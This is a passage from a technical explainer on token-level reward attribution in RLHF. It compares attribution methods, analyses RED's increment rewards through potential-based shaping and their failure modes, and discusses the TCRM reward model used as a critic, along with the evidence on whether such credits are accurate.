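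Some disagreement is expected because a contribution counts only what a component adds directly at the last position, while a swap changes the component's output at every position, and later layers process that changed output. Early layers help represent the meaning of each word, so replacing their output can alter everything that follows, even if they add little to the score directly. Nadaf also suggests that when a late component changes, parallel parts of the network can compensate.

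The experiment compares components rather than words, so it doesn't test increments or any other per-token credit. But in the experiment, an exact sum failed to predict the effect of an intervention. Increments also form an exact sum, so they might fail in the same way.

### Splitting a jump into features

A sparse autoencoder, the tool used in the GPT-J study, can make an internal split easier to interpret. Each feature has an activation f_i and a direction d_i in the hidden state, and Nadaf writes the reward as

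r ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i) + a constant.

The product w·d_i is the reward per unit of feature i. If it were strongly negative for an apologetic-language feature, the score would drop whenever that feature became active. Nadaf lists this as a future experiment and hasn't run it on the two models.

The sum is approximate because the autoencoder loses some of the hidden state. A developer can avoid this loss by building the features into the reward model, so that the scalar head receives only the feature activations. The sum is then exact, but this doesn't guarantee that each feature corresponds to a single recognisable idea.

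Features belong to a position rather than a token, but they can help explain a running score. Computing them after every token splits each change in the score into changes in the features' contributions. A fall of 1.3 at a web address might consist of −1.5 from a URL feature and +0.2 from all the others. This would suggest what the reward model picked up at that point. If the prefix scores are noise, though, the split would only divide that noise among the features.

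### Comparing the methods

In this table, n is the number of tokens, or of larger units if the method groups tokens. The first row describes the increments that Li and colleagues use in RED.

| Method | Question answered | Passes needed | Do the credits sum to the final reward? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increments | How did the running score change at this token? | 1 forward | Yes, minus the prompt-only score | Score at every position |
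| Null token, exact | How would the reward change with a blank here? | n + 1 forward | No | Final scores for edited inputs |
| Null token, gradient | About how much would it change? | 1 forward, 1 backward per score | No | Model weights |
| Attention weights | Where does the last position draw information from? | 1 forward | Yes, by rescaling | Attention weights |
| Exact Shapley values | What is this token's average contribution over all orders? | 2ⁿ forward | Yes, minus the blank score | Final scores for edited texts |
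| Owen values | What is it when other groups stay whole? | On the order of n² forward | Yes, minus the blank score | Final scores for edited texts |
| Implicit reward | How did preference training change this token's probability? | 1 forward in each of 2 models | Only to the policy's own implicit reward | Token probabilities from both models |
| Component contributions | Which parts of the network add to the score? | 1 forward | Yes, but over components | Internal activations and head weights |
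| Activation swapping | How does the reward change when a component's output changes? | About 1 forward per component | No | Ability to edit activations |
| Sparse features | Which learned features add to the score? | 1 forward, after training the autoencoder | Approximately; exactly if built in | Internal activations and head weights |

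## Using increments as rewards in training

Increments show where a response gained or lost reward, and a training algorithm can also give them to the policy as rewards, one per token. Standard RLHF gives the policy a single reward after it has chosen hundreds of tokens. Li and colleagues designed RED to spread that reward over the response.

### What RED pays

RED takes the increments from an ordinary reward model and can leave part of the reward at the end. With a mixing weight c between 0 and 1, token t earns

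r_t = c · (s_t − s_(t−1)) + (1 − c) · f_t,

where f_t is the final reward at the last token and 0 everywhere else. The usual penalty for straying from the reference model still applies at each token.

For the earlier answer "It is Rome", with its invented scores, the payments are:

| Token | Standard RLHF (c = 0) | c = 0.5 | Increments only (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | −0.30 | −0.6 |
| is | 0 | +0.05 | +0.1 |
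| Rome | 0 | +1.90 | +3.8 |
| End token | +3.1 | +1.95 | +0.8 |
| Total | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The totals differ only by c times the prompt-only score of −1.0. This shift is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't change how the responses compare.

RED uses the reward model's existing scalar head and trains nothing new. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment by Zhang (2026), mistakenly describes it as fitting a linear probe to the reward model's hidden states.

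### Results with RED

Li and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and answering questions from Nectar, a dataset of chat prompts with ranked answers. They set c to 0.5 when summarising with the two newer models and to 1 otherwise. The table compares RED with standard PPO, first by average reward on test prompts and then by GPT-4's choice between the two policies' answers.

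| Task and base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | GPT-4 prefers RED | GPT-4 prefers PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | 33.0% | 19.5% |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 51.5% | 43.5% |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 51.5% | 46.0% |

Qwen2.5 also improved, from 4.16 to 4.50 on questions and from 0.62 to 1.67 on summaries. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 comparisons per row. If so, the gaps on questions are at least two standard errors wide, but the gaps on summaries are only about one standard error wide and could easily be due to chance. When twenty people chose the best of three answers to questions, they picked RED's answer 42% of the time and PPO's 23.5% of the time.

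The reward gains call for some caution because RED's policy also moved further from the reference model early in training. PPO might have closed part of the reward gap with a weaker penalty for moving away from that model.

A third task used separate models for helpfulness and harm, and the results were mixed. With LLaMA and a version of PPO that adjusts the weight on harm during training, RED improved both scores. With RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt, RED raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe answers from 44% to 37%.

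The RLOO result is odd because RED should have no effect on standard RLOO, which only compares the total rewards of answers to the same prompt. RED shifts all of those totals by the same amount, so the shift cancels out. Any real difference must come from how the implementation uses the separate token rewards.

### Why the best policy stays the same

In its simplest form, a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the probability of each token according to the rewards from that token onward, since a token can't affect rewards that came before it. Standard RLHF gives every token the full final reward, s_n. With increments, the rewards from token t onward are

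d_t + … + d_n = s_n − s_(t−1).

The difference is s_(t−1), the score of the prefix before token t. It's already settled when the policy chooses token t, which makes it a baseline, a quantity that an algorithm can subtract without changing the average update. Its average contribution to the update is

s_(t−1) · Σ π(v) ∇log π(v) = s_(t−1) · Σ ∇π(v) = s_(t−1) · ∇1 = 0.

Here π(v) is the probability of next token v given the text so far, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The first step uses the identity π ∇log π = ∇π. The second holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

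Nothing in this derivation requires the prefix scores to be accurate. But they do affect the noise. Suppose that after "It is" the policy writes "Rome" or "Milan" with equal probability, for final rewards of 4 and 0. Raising the log odds of "Rome" changes log π by +0.5 for "Rome" and −0.5 for "Milan". Multiplying these by the reward minus the prefix score gives the update to the log odds of "Rome":

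| Prefix score before the city | Update after "Rome" | Update after "Milan" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | −3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A score of 0 has the same effect as standard RLHF. A score of 2 is the true forecast and removes all the noise, while a score of 10 makes a single update point in the wrong direction half the time. An ordinary reward model may produce either kind of score.

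Subtracting even an accurate forecast doesn't always reduce the noise. If the policy writes "Rome" 70% of the time, the forecast is 2.8 but the baseline that minimizes noise is 1.2, and subtracting 2.8 makes the update noisier than subtracting nothing.

### Potential-based shaping

RED is an instance of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. They showed that one can pick any function Φ of the current state, called a potential, and add

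γΦ(state after the action) − Φ(state before the action)

to the reward for each action without changing which policy is best. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

The rewards equal the increments when γ is 1 and Φ is the prefix score for an unfinished response and 0 for a finished one. In the example, the end token's reward is then its original 3.1, plus 0, minus the 2.3 at "Rome", or 0.8. The potential of the finished response has to be 0, or the final reward would count twice.

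Li and colleagues use this result to argue that RED is safe, and they also prove the stronger result that shaping leaves the true advantage of every token unchanged. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the rewards still to come. It updates the policy using the advantage, which measures how much better a token turned out than the critic predicted.

But if the advantages are the same, PPO with a perfect critic makes the same updates with or without RED. Any improvement has to come from the ways real training departs from this ideal.

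### Where the guarantee fails

Discounting is one such departure. If an algorithm pays plain increments and uses a discount factor below 1, the discounted rewards from token t onward are

γ^(n−t) s_n − s_(t−1) + (1 − γ) · [s_t + γ s_(t+1) + … + γ^(n−1−t) s_(n−1)].

The last term rewards the policy for high prefix scores, regardless of the final score. At γ = 0.99, keeping the score one point higher for the next 100 tokens adds 0.63 points to the return. Using γ in the shaping formula as well would fix this. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by setting γ to 1.

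They do, however, cut the advantage estimates short, as most PPO implementations do. With no discounting, the usual estimate is

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = r_t + V(after token t) − V(before token t).

V is the critic's forecast, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on later rewards instead of the critic. Li and colleagues use λ = 0.95. If the critic still outputs zero everywhere, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of the final reward under standard RLHF. RED gives each token its increment immediately, so early tokens get a signal before the critic has learned anything. This could explain part of RED's advantage over standard RLHF.

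The same setting can reward temporary increases in the score. If a token raises the prefix score by 3 points and the response loses all 3 points 50 tokens later, the token still has an estimated advantage of about 2.8. The policy can therefore learn to write openings that score well only for a while. This advantage remains unless the critic has learned to predict the fall. The problem matters most with ordinary reward models.

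Normalisation can do more damage. Shifting and rescaling all advantages in a batch together is mostly harmless, but shifting the increments within each response so that they average zero gives every response a total reward of zero. The good answer about Rome then gets the same total as the wrong one about Milan. Rescaling each token position separately doesn't erase the total, but it changes how much each position counts relative to the others.

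The baseline argument also doesn't apply to attention credits, because they depend on the complete response. The total credit assigned before token t can change with what the policy writes afterwards, so it isn't a baseline, and the average update can change.

### Is one reward per response enough?

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, apply the baseline argument in reverse. They assume that each token has a true but unknown reward and that the response's reward is the sum of these. The full sum equals the rewards from token t onward plus the rewards of the earlier tokens. The earlier rewards depend only on the prefix, so including them doesn't change the average update. An algorithm that gives every token the response's full reward therefore has the same average update as one that uses the true token rewards.

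They conclude that developers can treat the training algorithm as a black box and work on a better response-level reward model. They list RED, under its earlier name R3HF, among methods that assume a reward model trained on complete responses can judge partial ones, and call that assumption largely heuristic.

The theorem is about averages over unlimited samples, but training uses a limited number. Suppose a response has 100 independent choices, each of which raises or lowers the final reward by one point with equal probability. If every choice receives the whole reward, the other 99 choices add noise with a standard deviation of about 9.9 points to that choice's one-point effect.

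Suppose the prefix score now tracks the running total exactly. Using increments as rewards removes the noise from earlier choices but not from later ones. The signal for the last choice has no noise, the signal for the 51st has 7 points of noise, and the signal for the first still has 9.9. To remove the later noise as well, the algorithm has to lower λ and rely mainly on the increments close to the token, which introduces bias if the prefix scores are inaccurate.

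Zhang argues that when all actions share one baseline, the variance of the total update grows in proportion to the number of actions. He accepts that giving every token the same credit works reasonably well for single answers of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, because few of the tokens are critical decisions. His argument is stronger for an agent that takes 100 turns, where choosing the right tool gets the same credit as formatting the output.

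He and colleagues concede much of this. They expect PPO to have smoother updates than algorithms with one baseline per prompt, because some partial answers are much more promising than others. They also say that turning response rewards into precise token rewards may help, since practice can fall short of the theory. They propose an algorithm, TRePO, that estimates token advantages from extra rollouts, but they don't test it. Their disagreement with RED is therefore smaller than their title suggests. Both groups accept that token rewards can speed up learning, but it remains unclear whether a given reward model's increments are accurate enough to do so.

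### One model as reward model and critic

TCRM, which trains prefix scores to forecast the final reward, offers better baselines. In his PPO experiments, Nikulkov gives the final reward at the last token rather than giving each token its increment. He uses the TCRM model's prefix scores as the critic's forecasts, with γ and λ both set to 1. The advantage of token t is then s_n − s_(t−1), which equals the sum of the increments from token t onward. With a frozen TCRM model, the method therefore amounts to RED without a separate critic and with more accurate prefix scores.

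The policy in these experiments was Llama 3.1 8B, and the reward models were the same size. Nikulkov tried several setups. One kept the TCRM frozen in both roles, and another added a small trainable adapter (LoRA) to turn it into a critic.

| | Standard PPO | TCRM with LoRA | Frozen TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak GPU memory | 75.1 GB | 54.9 GB (−27%) | 54.8 GB (−27%) |
| Time per training step | 66.4 s | 67.7 s (+2%) | 54.1 s (−19%) |
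| Time spent updating the critic | 12.4 s | 13.0 s | 0 s |

Gemini 3 Pro compared the quality of the two policies' answers to 1,000 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. It preferred the TCRM policy's answer 33.7% of the time and the standard policy's 34.3% of the time. It rated 9.2% of pairs as ties, and its verdict depended on the order for the other 22.8%. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so a modest gap in either direction is possible.

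These judgments apply to the LoRA version, which saved memory but no time. The abstract puts the 19% time saving next to a claim of matching quality, but that saving came from the frozen version, and the evidence for its quality is similar scores from a separate reward model. The frozen version also drifted 26% less from the starting policy, perhaps because it avoided the noise of critic updates.

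A frozen critic can work with λ = 1, even though its forecasts become outdated as the policy improves. The forecasts serve only as baselines in this case, so outdated ones add noise but don't bias the average update.

A critic that starts out accurate also helps. Nikulkov's standard critic, initialized from an ordinary reward model, took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Freezing the policy for 25 steps while the critic trained led to worse results, because those steps used training data without improving the policy.

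TCRM saves memory compared with PPO, but not compared with RLOO and similar algorithms, which already work without a critic. For users of those algorithms, the appeal of TCRM would be a baseline that changes along the response.

### Training gains as evidence about credit

A test by Li and colleagues suggests that faster learning from increments doesn't confirm that they reward the right tokens. They added random noise to every token reward except the last and subtracted the total noise from the last, so that each response's total stayed the same. At the highest setting, the noise was as large as the typical variation in the response's token rewards. RED still beat standard PPO, even though about half the variance in each token's reward was random.

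In another experiment, they changed only how the prompt-only score was handled, spreading it evenly over the tokens so that the total equaled the final reward exactly. This doesn't change the best policy, but the average test reward with LLaMA on questions was 2.77 instead of 3.48. If such a change can move the result by 0.7 points, RED's 2-point lead over PPO is a poor measure of how well it assigns credit.

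Attention credits also helped in one setup and hurt in another. They improved training for Chan and colleagues, but in the experiments of Li and colleagues they did worse than standard PPO on questions, with a reward of −0.43 against PPO's 1.46.

The increments could be right even if training on them brings no improvement, because perfect forecasts add nothing for PPO if its critic is already accurate. A training experiment that tests credit would have to compare the real increments with increments computed from random prefix scores of the same size, using the same critic settings and the same distance from the reference model.

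Li and colleagues also checked the credits directly. They showed 20 people responses with their token rewards and asked whether the rewards suited the most important words. The participants answered "reasonable" in 97% of cases, but they had nothing to compare the rewards with. Mixing in responses with shuffled rewards would show how often people call those reasonable.
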